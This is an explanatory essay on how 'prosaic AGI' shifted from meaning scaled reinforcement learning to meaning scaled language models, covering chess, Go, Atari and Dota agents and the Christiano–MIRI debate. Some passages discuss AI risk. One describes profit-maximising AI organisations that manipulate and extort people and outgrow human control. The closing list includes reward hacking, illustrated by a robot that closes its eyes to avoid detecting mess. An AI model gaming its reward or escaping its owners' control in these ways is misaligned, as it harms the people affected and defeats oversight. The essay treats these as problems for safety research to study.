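# How "prosaic AGI" came to mean scaled language models

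## What the term says, and the two kinds of training behind it

Prosaic AGI is artificial general intelligence built without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano introduced the term in a November 2016 essay, where he expected a superhuman system of this kind to come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error for a numerical reward. After OpenAI presented the large language model GPT-3 in 2020, many writers began to use the term more specifically for a much bigger system like GPT-3, though the stated definition hardly changed.

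The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). This definition concerns what a system can do and leaves open how anyone would build it. The word "prosaic" adds the condition that the builders use the kinds of method they already have.

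### Networks, scaling and alignment

Those methods belong to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units. Each unit receives numbers from the layer before it and passes a number on, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. A training procedure sets the weights automatically. It gives the network an example, measures how wrong the output was as a single number (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. It repeats this with the next example, millions of times. Bengio and colleagues explain that in a network for images, the early layers might come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces, without a programmer specifying either. The weights and a few similar numbers are the network's parameters.

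Scaling means improving a system by adding parameters, data and computing power (compute) while keeping the method much the same. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between these quantities and performance. If these relationships hold for long enough, building a more capable system requires more money and chips but no new theory, which is why scaling and prosaic AGI are so often mentioned together. However, the laws are based on observation, and nothing guarantees that they will continue to hold.

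Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Christiano wrote about prosaic AGI because of this problem, and most of the later discussion comes from people who work on it. They have reason to care about the training signal, because a loss or a reward is a number that a computer can calculate, and it may only roughly match what the designers wanted.

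### Two ways to learn chess

A network can learn chess from a pile of recorded games or by playing. Researchers have tried both.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained networks of 50 million parameters on games that people had played on the website Lichess. They started with about a billion games and kept only those of players below a chosen rating. Each game was a line of text in ordinary chess notation, and the network was trained only to predict the next character. It received neither the board position nor the rules. Each line ended with the game's result, which the network also had to predict.

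The signal in this kind of training is the cross-entropy loss. For a single prediction it equals −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to what actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. Suppose 100 recorded games reach the same position, and 70 players take a pawn, 25 lose their queen and 5 find a winning sacrifice. The average loss is lowest when the network gives these moves probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, so training rewards the network for accurately predicting what the players do, including their blunders.

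Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, went the other way. Their program, AlphaZero, started with random weights, the rules of chess and no human games at all. Its network takes in a position and puts out two things: a list of move probabilities p, and a value v, which estimates the final result. AlphaZero plays against itself. Before each move it runs 800 simulations of how play might go on, guided by the network's current outputs, and the simulations yield a second and usually better list of move probabilities, π. At the end of the game the rules supply a score z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

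(z − v)² − π · log p

together with a small term that discourages large weights. The squared part pulls the value estimate towards the real result. The other part pulls the network's move probabilities towards those that the search arrived at. A better network makes for a better search, and a better search supplies better targets for the network, so the program can improve with no outside example to copy.

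The second part of that formula is also a cross-entropy, with the same form as the loss for the network trained on game records, so the two kinds of training differ less in their algebra than one might expect. They differ in where the target comes from. For the network trained on game records, the target is the move a person made, while for the other it is the move produced by a search, which depends on who won the earlier games.

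The data also come from different sources. AlphaZero generated its own by playing 44 million games during nine hours of training. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games and 64 to train the network. After four hours, AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, which was then the world-champion chess program. In a 100-game match between the two, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest.

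AlphaZero and the networks of Zhang and colleagues differ in much besides the training signal. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues offer a closer comparison in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). They took AlphaZero's design but replaced self-play with human games from Lichess, training the model to predict the move a human would play instead of finding the best one. They built nine versions of this model, called Maia, each trained on 12 million games between players of similar rating. At its best, Maia predicted the human's move about 53% of the time, compared with at most 46% for Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, and 41% for Stockfish. When the researchers let Maia search ahead for the best move, as AlphaZero does, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

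McIlroy-Young and colleagues report that 12 million games of self-play are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength. Training on the same number of human games taught Maia to imitate an amateur well. The comparison is imperfect because Maia also plays without search, but the amount of data can hardly explain the gap in strength.

Zhang and colleagues found that a network trained on prediction can sometimes beat the people it learned from. They trained one network on players rated up to 1000 and another on players rated up to 1300, and both reached a rating of about 1500, which is roughly that of an average player on Lichess. The gain appeared only when the researchers lowered the "temperature", a setting that controls how strongly the program favours its most probable move. At the ordinary setting, an ideal predictor plays each move as often as its sources do, so its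 expected result is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best of them. At a temperature near zero, it almost always plays the most common move, which amounts to a majority vote. If three players each blunder in a different one of three positions, the majority is right in all three, although each player is right in only two.

The vote helps only if the players make different mistakes. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 gained nothing, which Zhang and colleagues connect to a lack of variety in the data. Voting also seems a poor way to find moves that hardly any of the recorded players would consider, the sort that self-play can discover. Prediction therefore doesn't limit a model to the level of its sources, but voting can take it only a little above them.

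### From chess to text

Language models learn the way the record-reading chess networks do, but from writing of every kind instead of game records. Developers call this first and broadest stage pretraining. According to Bengio and colleagues, a leading model goes through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Text is very convenient as training data. People have already written it, and nobody has to grade it because the next word in the document is the answer the model has to predict.

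Reinforcement learning (RL) always needs a way to grade attempts. In chess, the rules determine the result, so games can be scored automatically, as often as the programmers like. No set of rules can score a legal brief or a year spent running a company, and each attempt at running the company would also take a year. This difference largely explains why self-play succeeded at board games while text prediction produced systems with a little knowledge of nearly everything.

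Developers now use both kinds of training. After pretraining, they apply reinforcement learning (RL) to the same network, rewarding answers that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, answers that a computer verifies as correct. The result still counts as a language model because it began with text prediction. An RL agent chooses actions in an environment and is trained mostly through reward. AlphaZero is a clear example. The distinction becomes less clear as RL makes up more of language models' training.

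### The broad thesis and the narrow thesis

With these two kinds of training in view, it is possible to state two claims that are easy to confuse:

- The broad thesis: existing deep learning methods, in some combination and at greater scale, can reach AGI.
- The narrow thesis: scaling language models trained mainly to predict text can reach AGI.

The narrow thesis implies the broad one. Predicting text is an existing deep learning method, so if more of it leads to AGI, then some existing method does. But the broad thesis could be true without the narrow one. For example, a descendant of AlphaZero might learn by trial and error in increasingly rich simulated worlds, never pretrain on text, and eventually match people at almost all cognitive tasks. The broad thesis would then be true even if language models had stopped improving years before.

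A model trained in both ways is harder to classify. Suppose a model starts with text prediction, gets most of its ability from reinforcement learning afterwards, and reaches AGI. The broad thesis clearly covers it. Whether the narrow thesis does depends on how one measures "mainly". One could compare the compute spent on each stage or how much each stage adds to the model's abilities, and the two measures may give different answers.

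Because the narrow thesis implies the broad one, somebody who gives the narrow thesis a probability of 30% has to give the broad thesis at least 30%, and can consistently give it 80%. If language models keep improving with scale, both theses become more likely. If they stop improving, that counts directly against the narrow thesis, but against the broad thesis only to the extent that language models were its most promising route to AGI. A critic who argues from the failings of language models that prosaic AGI is impossible therefore also needs to show that no other combination of existing methods would do better, which may be true.

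### Definition and use

The definition of prosaic AGI is close to the broad thesis because it mentions no architecture, kind of data or training signal. But when many people used the term, they came to picture something closer to the narrow thesis. The systems people associate with a term can change without anyone noticing, even when its definition stays the same. A dictionary could have defined "telephone" in much the same way in 1980 and 2020, though a reader in 1980 would have pictured an object with a cord.

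The range of methods called "prosaic" is especially likely to change because the term's definition depends on the date. Methods that were new in one year are existing methods a few years later, so the same definition can cover game-playing agents in 2016 and language models as well in 2020.

The wording has held fairly steady. AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?*, an undated introductory entry that was online in October 2025, still quotes Christiano's phrases about AGI that reveals no "fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence". It then restates the assumption more plainly, saying that the techniques already in use are sufficient for AGI "if scaled far enough". This is a small shift, since a builder might also avoid new ideas by combining old techniques cleverly, without scaling them. But the entry does not mention language models, and its examples of prosaic alignment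 work include debate and preference learning, neither of which is specific to one kind of network.

The change in use is harder to establish. There seems to be no published history of the term, so the evidence is a series of dated texts, from the 2016 essay to disputes in 2025 and 2026. If a writer uses "prosaic AGI" and then discusses only larger successors to GPT-3, that is a sign of the narrower picture, though the writer may have had other systems in mind and simply been focused on this one. The texts also come largely from a small circle of people who write about alignment, so although they can show that a use existed by a certain date, we can't use them to establish how common it was.

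## The 2016 essay that introduced prosaic AGI

Paul Christiano published the essay on his blog on 19 November 2016 as "Prosaic AI control". When he reposted it in November 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, he had changed "control" to "alignment". He wanted to settle what alignment researchers should work on. Nobody knew how to build an AGI, so some people thought serious work should wait until the problem arose or until researchers had learned more about powerful AI. Christiano replied that if AGI might come from methods already in use, researchers might already know what kind of system they would have to align. He added that if they still couldn't do anything useful, that was a reason to worry.

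### What counts as prosaic

Christiano described prosaic AGI as a system that could replicate human behaviour and that involved no "qualitatively new ideas" about how intelligence works and no "unknown unknowns", meaning surprises that nobody had thought to prepare for. Its builders would still find out which approach works, fill in many details of design and training, and collect experimental data. Whether a discovery counts as qualitatively new is a matter of judgement, and Christiano offered no test for it in the essay.

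Christiano sketched how somebody might build such a system. A large neural network could plausibly replicate "fast" human cognition, roughly what a person does at a glance, such as recognising a face. Combined with simple mechanisms like short- and long-term memory and attention (a way of selecting which information to use next), it might have all the parts that a human-level machine needs. In his 2018 summary of the essay for the Alignment Newsletter, the researcher Rohin Shah gave the likely training method as "some variant of RL" (reinforcement learning). Christiano leaned towards reinforcement learning only for the training, and his description of the parts would suit a language model about as well as a game-playing agent.

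Christiano explained the term at more length in an interview that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours released in October 2018. The host, Robert Wiblin, asked how far the design of AI systems could change before they stopped being prosaic. Christiano answered from the point of view of an alignment researcher whom AI researchers have given a black box. The box takes inputs, produces outputs, and adjusts itself to do better once somebody specifies how good the outputs were. Its builders choose an objective and a very broad class of possible models, then search the class for a model that scores well. Christiano said that an alignment researcher need not care much about what is inside a system that fits this pattern, even if the machine learning researchers of 2018 would have found it very unfamiliar.

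Christiano's 2018 account of what counts as prosaic is looser than the 2016 essay's. The essay's wording excludes any system that relies on a deep new idea about intelligence, while the 2018 account excludes such a system only if the idea changes the alignment problem. A strange new architecture that still learned from a score could therefore count as prosaic under the 2018 account but not under the essay's wording.

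Learning chess from recorded games and learning it through self-play both fit the black box. However, Christiano told 80,000 Hours that the form of the objective may matter to an alignment researcher, and the two kinds of training have different objectives. A move from RL agents to text predictors therefore stays within his definition, but it changes the objective, the one feature of the black box that he thought might matter for alignment work.

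### Why superhuman AI seemed to need reinforcement learning

Christiano's expectation about reinforcement learning was separate from the definition. It concerned superhuman systems in particular. He gave his reason in a parenthesis, without arguing for it, saying that "extending other frameworks to superhuman performance would require new ideas". A system that depended on such ideas might no longer count as prosaic. The Alignment Newsletter restates the reason in much the same way, saying that other approaches have no clear way to scale beyond human level.

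The main alternative was imitation, which seemed to stop at human level because a network trained to imitate people also learns their mistakes. Suppose that 100 doctors examine patients with the same rare disease. Twenty recognise it, and the other 80 diagnose a common illness with similar symptoms. A network trained to predict what the doctors wrote has its lowest average cross-entropy loss, about 0.50, when it gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.2. If it gave the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.99, its loss would rise to about 3.7, because most of the doctors wrote something else. Further training would push that probability back down towards 0.2.

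Majority voting let the chess networks of Zhang and colleagues outperform their sources, but it would not help here because the majority is wrong. A reward based on a later laboratory test would favour the correct diagnosis even if no doctor had ever made it.

Reinforcement learning can again be limited by human ability when it relies on human judgement. The Alignment Newsletter discusses another of Christiano's proposals, in which an agent takes whatever action its human overseer would most approve of. With an ordinary chess player as overseer, such an agent would probably still lose to Garry Kasparov, because the overseer can grade moves only as well as he understands them. If he grades the result of the game instead, his weakness at chess no longer matters. The same issue of the newsletter describes a research plan from DeepMind, an AI company, for training agents on human evaluations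 of outcomes. This could take an agent past human level on tasks where judging the result is easier than producing it, such as designing a bridge that stays standing.

The game-playing systems of the time made this picture a natural one. Christiano wrote that it was easy to imagine a prosaic RL system learning to play games with superhuman competence and flexibility. But the claim does not rule out a human-level AGI that learned by imitation, and he included "replicate human behaviour" in his description of prosaic AGI. Nor does it rule out somebody finding the missing idea.

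Christiano was working on a candidate himself, called iterated amplification. A human first trains an AI weaker than the human. As the AI improves, the human uses several copies of it as assistants, so that together they remain smarter than the system they are training. Repeated often enough, this might produce a superhuman system without a superhuman teacher. The method, as Christiano normally imagined it, still used reinforcement learning. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019, he described each round of training as learning to do well on a reward function that the overseer defines. It differed from other RL systems in who supplied the reward and what help they had.

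### A company that maximises profit

Christiano worried about reinforcement learning (RL) because it needs a reward that a computer can calculate. His main example was a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which runs as software without human managers. If somebody used powerful enough RL to train a DAO to maximise its profit, it might outcompete human organisations at many profitable tasks. Some of these are welcome, such as making and selling cheaper goods, but they also include influencing government policy and extorting and manipulating people.

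At first this might turn out fairly well. The shareholders can capture the value the DAO creates as long as they keep effective control of its hardware and reward signal. While existing laws and institutions can still govern such organisations, they would probably benefit humanity even if they reinvested all their profits. Problems arise as AI improves and the DAOs become much more powerful than their owners or the police. Christiano saw no ready way to make a prosaic AGI represent the shareholders' interests, which include much besides profit, or to govern a world dominated by superhuman DAOs.

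Profit is a convenient example because it is a number in an account that a program can read and use as a reward. There is no such number for what the shareholders really want. The Alignment Newsletter connects the worry to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. A human manager who pursues profit usually keeps some sense of what the owners would find unacceptable, but an RL system is trained to raise a number that may not reflect those limits at all.

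A reader later objected to this way of describing RL. The reader pointed out that changing how a system thinks, as rewards do, is different from making it want reward, so well-chosen rewards might produce a mind that carries out human wishes. Christiano agreed that training need not produce a system that tries to get reward, only one that in fact gets a lot of it in situations like those it trained on. But he maintained that nobody knew how to choose rewards that would implement human wishes. His argument therefore still stands in a weaker form. Profit-based training might not create a machine that wants profit, but no one could say what kind of machine it would create.

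Christiano thought that restricting powerful RL systems might well work for a time, at some risk. Everyone would have to agree to use weakened systems, and anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage. If the systems were very powerful, a few defectors might overtake everybody else. He compared the situation to that of nuclear weapons, and thought it would be especially dangerous if AI progress was fast, alignment proved hard or politics was tense. He therefore wanted an aligned system that could compete with an unaligned one, so that being careful would put nobody at much of a disadvantage.

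No such system was in sight. Christiano described the existing proposals for alignment as research projects with long and unpredictable timetables. The Alignment Newsletter names two of them: inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from how they behave, and getting an AI to carry out instructions in natural language. Nobody could yet write a program that implemented either. The dangerous capability was closer to a working program, since people could already write code that might do superhuman reinforcement learning, given enough computing power and a lot of adjustment.

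### How much the unknown details matter

Christiano argued against waiting to do alignment research until the real system is available, because the work depends only weakly on most of what researchers would learn by waiting, such as the exact architecture, the optimisation strategy or the tricks that reduce noise in training. Researchers had no plausible approach that worked for even one setting of these details. Finding one would be a big accomplishment, and they could ask afterwards how sensitive it was to the details. Seeing the real system might make them several times more efficient, but he did not expect it to take them from having no idea how to proceed to understanding the problem.

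He also considered the worst case, in which each possible design needs a completely different approach to alignment. Even then, he wrote, knowing the design in advance speeds up the work by a factor of at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely design.

If p = 0.25, a researcher who has to choose now and works on the likeliest design has a 0.25 chance of doing useful work and a 0.75 chance of wasting the time. An hour of work by a researcher who already knew the design would be worth 1/0.25 = 4 times as much in expectation. On this reckoning, 20 years of work before the design is known are worth five years of work afterwards. That is a serious loss but much better than nothing, especially if there might not be five years left once the design is known.

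The factor of 4 is an upper limit because people working on one design usually learn something about the others. If half the value of their work carries over, the expected value of an hour is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625 hours, and knowing the design in advance makes that hour only 1.6 times as valuable.

Another reader asked whether the bound should use the probability of the *least* likely design. A field would presumably divide its effort among the possible designs in proportion to their probabilities. If a design with a probability of 0.05 then won, only a twentieth of the effort would have gone to it, and knowing the winner in advance would have increased that effort by a factor of 20. Christiano replied that he meant the expected impact of the first unit of effort, which would go to the most likely design. He acknowledged that someone unlucky might do radically worse.

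The bound is about averages, and it is less reassuring the smaller p is. If there were 100 equally likely designs, p would be 0.01 and the bound would be 100, which would be a fairly good argument for waiting. Christiano thought that the details most likely to matter were large decisions about architecture, and that there were far fewer options for these. The calculation also requires a list of possible designs and their probabilities, so someone who expects AGI to come from an idea nobody has had yet cannot use it. This is why the argument works much better for prosaic AGI than for AGI in general.

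### How likely it was

Christiano gave prosaic AGI a "reasonable chance" (more than 10%) and saw no convincing arguments against it. He thought one lesson of the previous 30 years was how well learning algorithms could do with lots of computing power and data, compared with approaches that require their designers to understand how to think. If prosaic AGI was possible, he saw a significant chance of broadly human-level AGI within 10 to 20 years (2026 to 2036).

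Christiano concluded from a probability of just over 10% that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, partly because of a guess about timing. He estimated that an hour of alignment work is perhaps ten times as important if AI arrives within 15 years as it is if AI arrives later, because research has diminishing returns and a later field would already have had many more hours of work. If the chance of an early arrival is only 10%, the early case has a weight of 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the late case has a weight of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so slightly more than half the value of an hour's work comes from the early case. Christiano also thought that AI was much more likely to be prosaic if it arrived early, since there would have been less time for new ideas. He made clear that the factor of ten was a rough guess, and the conclusion depends on it quite heavily.

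The work would probably also be useful even if AGI turned out not to be prosaic, because whatever people built would likely use many of the same techniques and so raise some of the same difficulties. He told 80,000 Hours that he felt this way even about expert systems, an older kind of AI that reasons from many hand-written rules and facts. A researcher who had worked on aligning them in the 1960s would have met many of the same philosophical problems, and the field would have had some practice. In 2019 he was a little more guarded. He told AI Impacts that if AGI wasn't prosaic, his solution might be totally useless, or might share some subproblems with the one people actually needed.

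To show that such forecasts are possible, he imagined someone in 1990 who had to describe a concrete way an AGI might work. He thought this person could easily have put 10 to 20% on the cluster of methods that he was calling prosaic in 2016. The figure would have been more like 20 to 40% if the question had been what a *prosaic* AGI would look like. By the 1/p rule, someone who assigned a probability of 20% and started work in 1990 would have lost at most a factor of five.

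This is weak evidence, because the example assumes that the methods popular in 2016 were the right answer, which was the point in dispute. In the interview two years later, Christiano called hindsight "complicated and hazardous". He still thought the figure for 1990 was safely above 10%, but did not know whether it was closer to 10% or to a third, and said he would defer to people who had done research at the time.

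Christiano also gave 80,000 Hours a longer argument, based on evolution, for why existing techniques might be enough. Evolution tries out random genomes, keeps those whose organisms reproduce best, varies them a little and repeats. This process fits his black box because it searches a broad class of designs for one that scores well, and it produced human intelligence. By a naive comparison with all the brains that have ever lived, he estimated that machine learning experiments some 20 orders of magnitude (a factor of 100 billion billion) larger than those of 2018 would certainly do the same. He thought that more spending and faster computers could close part of this gap, and that human engineers might need much less computation than evolution did.

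Christiano considered several objections. One was that the natural world may be too rich to simulate. He replied that most of the complexity that mattered came from other organisms, which a simulation of evolution would contain anyway. Another was that intelligence may have needed an extraordinary stroke of luck to evolve, and that people fail to notice this because they could only find themselves on a planet where it happened. In reply, he drew on work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Octopuses are quite intelligent, and their last common ancestor with humans was some kind of simple worm. Since intelligence seems to have arisen at least twice from that point, the lucky step, if there was one, probably came very early.

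He was less sure about abilities that take a long time to show their value. If the right kind of curiosity becomes useful only over a lifetime, a search has to run through many lifetimes to test each version of it. He also admitted that people interpret the same progress in opposite ways. In 2018 it seemed plausible to him that AI systems had become about as sophisticated as insects. On a scale from nothing to a human brain, an insect is a substantial part of the way. But an insect shows almost none of the reasoning that makes humans interesting, so someone else could conclude from the same systems that nearly everything remained to be done.

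If the argument from evolution works, it supports the broad thesis but gives little support to the narrow one about language models. Evolution selects organisms by how well they do in the world, which is much closer to learning from reward than to predicting text.

### MIRI's objection

The strongest opposition came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. Some of its researchers granted that prosaic AGI was possible, but thought nobody would be able to align it. In their view, the most likely way to build an aligned AI was to understand intelligence far more deeply than anyone yet did. They expected serious trouble if people built AGI without that understanding.

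Christiano explained the reasoning behind this view to 80,000 Hours. A training procedure searches a huge class of networks for one that scores well, and the network it finds has a particular way of thinking. The builders specified the search but may know almost nothing about what it found. MIRI's researchers wanted to understand such ways of thinking directly, so that people could reason about whether a system was aligned and perhaps design it more efficiently. Much of the institute's published research was therefore on basic theory, such as how an agent should make decisions and what it means for an agent to be part of the world it acts in.

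Christiano replied in the essay that nobody was entitled to much confidence that the problem was unsolvable. Showing this would require ruling out every possible solution, and no argument that aligning prosaic AGI was infeasible came close to doing so. He also argued that the research was worth doing even if MIRI was right. If prosaic AGI cannot be aligned, people need to know this well in advance, because they could not catch up after building it and would have to coordinate to avoid a catastrophe. AI researchers would probably need strong evidence before they seriously moved to a different approach, and an honest attempt to solve the problem is a good way to get it.

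The second reply is more persuasive. It is hard to prove that something can't be done, which is a reason to doubt a proof, but people often have good grounds for thinking a project hopeless without one. Finding out is valuable whichever side is right, but only if the attempt ends in a clear result. Years of work that neither succeeded nor showed why it had failed would leave the disagreement largely unresolved.

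By August 2019 the disagreement was more specific but about as large. Christiano told AI Impacts there was at least a one-in-three chance of solving the problem on paper in advance, completely enough that no extra engineering would be needed. He thought MIRI's researchers put this chance close to zero. In 2018 he had told 80,000 Hours that alignment techniques for systems like those that already existed were somewhat more likely than not to be possible. The two estimates are compatible because a method can exist without anyone finding it on paper beforehand.

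Christiano wrote that some of MIRI's pessimism was about organisations. Even if the theory showed that alignment was only a little harder than building an AI, a large organisation in a hurry would have to get some extra steps right amid chaos. Another part came from an analogy with evolution, the process Christiano also used to argue that AGI was feasible. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans ended up with goals of their own. Christiano replied that if people tried to breed a docile, friendly animal slightly smarter than themselves, it might well work. MIRI's researchers doubted that such an animal would stay friendly after its intelligence or its situation changed radically. He replied that it only had to help its breeders produce the next, slightly smarter generation. He said that the two sides had not been able to get any further on this point.

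They had also argued about whether iterated amplification could work. *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, a critique on the forum LessWrong that includes Christiano's replies, argues in addition to its specific objections that too much of the proposal was still open. Resolving one difficulty seemed to make others worse, so no single version of the scheme met all the objections at once. Christiano accepted that the difficulties were legitimate, but not that they showed a deep obstacle. He told AI Impacts that he had seen many technical problems that resisted the first few attempts but were solved after ten years of effort.

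## Deep reinforcement learning from Atari games to text, 2013 to 2022

When Christiano wrote in 2016 that superhuman AI would probably come from reinforcement learning (RL), the most celebrated AI systems were agents that had learned to play games. Eight months earlier, one of them had beaten Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles at the board game Go. Christiano and his colleagues later developed a way to train agents on human judgements instead of game scores. Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI applied nearly the same method to language models.

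### Agents that learned to play games

In deep reinforcement learning, a deep neural network chooses or evaluates an agent's actions. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind had an early success with DQN, a network they trained on seven games for the Atari 2600, an old home console (*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2013). Most earlier RL systems that worked from images had relied on hand-designed features. DQN received only the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, with no labels for objects such as balls or submarines. Its reward was the change in the score.

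For each action a in a situation s, the network puts out a number Q(s, a), its estimate of all the reward still to come if the agent takes that action and plays well afterwards. Good estimates have to agree with each other from one step to the next. If the action brings a reward r and leads to a new situation s′, training therefore reduces

(r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available next, and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the network values a move to the left at 5. The move earns 1 point, and the best action after it has a value of 6. With γ = 0.9 the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so training raises the estimate from 5 towards 6.4. Over many repetitions, the value of a reward spreads back to the actions that made it possible, even if they came much earlier in the game.

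DQN began by pressing buttons at random and slowly shifted to the actions it valued most, though it kept a tenth of its choices random throughout training. It trained on each game for 10 million frames. That is somewhere between two and eight days of play, depending on whether the count includes the frames that the agent skipped. The average scores of DQN and of an expert player who had practised each game for about two hours were as follows:

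| Game | Random play | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

DQN beat the expert at three games and lost badly at three others. Mnih and colleagues attributed the losses to the longer strategies those games require. People were impressed that one design, with practically the same settings, could learn all seven games. However, each game needed its own network, trained from scratch, so nothing DQN learned from Breakout helped it with Pong. Success across 57 Atari games came only in 2020, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on RL and games.

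DeepMind also built AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol. Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position and about 150 moves in a game, which makes far too many possible games for a program to search them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes a network that first learned to imitate people, training on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it could predict an expert's next move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself. When it won a game, training made all the moves it had played in that game more probable, and when it lost, less probable. After this RL stage, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original network.

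Another network learned from 30 million self-play games to predict the winner from a position, and a search procedure combined the networks to choose each move. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. Although the RL network was stronger than the imitator, the search worked better when it took its candidate moves from the imitator. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one. The system described in their 2016 paper thus depended on both imitation and RL.

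*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind, describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. It started from random weights and trained by the same kind of self-play that AlphaZero later applied to chess. After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat that version 100–0.

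The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did and was the stronger player at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. This result supports what Christiano had asserted in parentheses the year before, that RL could pass human level where imitation would not. Silver and colleagues similarly wrote that human data "may impose a ceiling" on a system's performance. Go, however, has exact rules and a clear winner.

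OpenAI chose a messier game, Dota 2, in which two teams of five players fight over a map that each team can see only partly. A game lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, which made about 20,000 decisions per game and chose each one from at least 8,000 possible actions. Its network had 159 million parameters and learned by self-play, with rewards for winning and for smaller things such as collecting resources. OpenAI trained it with an existing RL algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which updates the network in small steps to avoid changing its behaviour too much at once.

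OpenAI Five beat OG, the Dota world champions, by two games to none on 13 April 2019. It had about 45,000 years of playing experience, according to OpenAI (2019). Members of the public then played 7,257 games against it and won 42. It won 99% of the games even excluding the 3,140 that the human players abandoned. It played a simplified version of Dota, in which it could use only 17 of the 117 characters. Ordinary program code handled some choices, such as the order of purchases, and it received the state of the game as a list of numbers instead of as pixels.

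OpenAI's researchers had picked Dota because they thought it was out of reach of existing algorithms, and they expected to need new ideas, such as ways of planning at several levels at once. OpenAI reported that the fundamental improvement it had needed was scale. In an earlier post, quoted in NVIDIA's *AI Learns to Play Dota 2 with Human Precision*, the team wrote that RL could produce long-term planning "without fundamental advances, contrary to our own expectations". This made the project a strong example for supporters of the broad prosaic AGI thesis. But 45,000 years of experience is possible only in a simulation, and OpenAI acknowledged that this amount could be impractical elsewhere.

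### Universe, a plan for one general agent

All these agents were specialists. The most direct plan for getting from them to general intelligence was OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), a software platform released 16 days after Christiano's essay. It let an agent use a computer as a person does, by receiving the screen's pixels and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse, so any program could become a training task. The first release had about a thousand environments. Most were small browser games, and the rest included Atari games, Grand Theft Auto V, and 80 exercises in using web pages, from clicking a button to answering an email.

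OpenAI pointed out that AlphaGo could win at Go, but nobody could explain the rules of another board game to it and expect it to play. Agents started each task with no knowledge and tried random actions over tens of millions of trials. OpenAI proposed training a single agent on a very wide range of tasks, so that it would build up knowledge of the world and ways of solving problems that it could reuse on new tasks. OpenAI thought an agent that could quickly master unfamiliar environments in this way would be a major step towards general intelligence.

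Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told MIT Technology Review that the platform's most important product would be general-purpose algorithms, which people could then apply to robotics, language "and whatever else". In *Issue 19* of his newsletter, Import AI, Clark (2016) concluded from the effort he and his OpenAI colleagues had put into Universe that the new competition in AI would be over environments and computation, "rather than static datasets". He was right about computation, but the systems that overtook game-playing agents a few years later learned from an enormous static dataset of text.

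The launch post already showed signs of trouble. RL needs a reward, but only 100 of the 1,000 browser games had one, and OpenAI had to train a separate network to read the score off the screen. Web pages have no score. RL failed on some of the browser tasks because the agent almost never achieved a success it could learn from. Suppose that booking a flight takes ten correct clicks in a row, with 20 places to click each time. An agent that clicks at random will succeed about once in 10 trillion attempts. OpenAI solved such tasks by having the agent imitate recordings of people.

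Andrej Karpathy, who worked on the web tasks, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that the project was so early that the team should not have been working on it. An agent that presses keys at random and waits for a reward gets too little to learn from, and in Karpathy's view it lacked the representations of the world that a network acquires from pretraining. By 2025 developers were again training agents to use a keyboard and mouse, but they started from language models. Karpathy's judgement benefits from hindsight, but it fits the difficulties that OpenAI had described at the time.

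### Safety problems posed for agents

Researchers who worried about AI also had agents in mind. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five research problems about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a designer did not intend. Christiano was one of the six authors. They illustrated all five with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because the shortest way across the room goes through it.
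- Reward hacking: a robot that earns reward when it detects no mess closes its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: the robot must learn what its users would think after hours of inspection, although they can't spend hours on every attempt.
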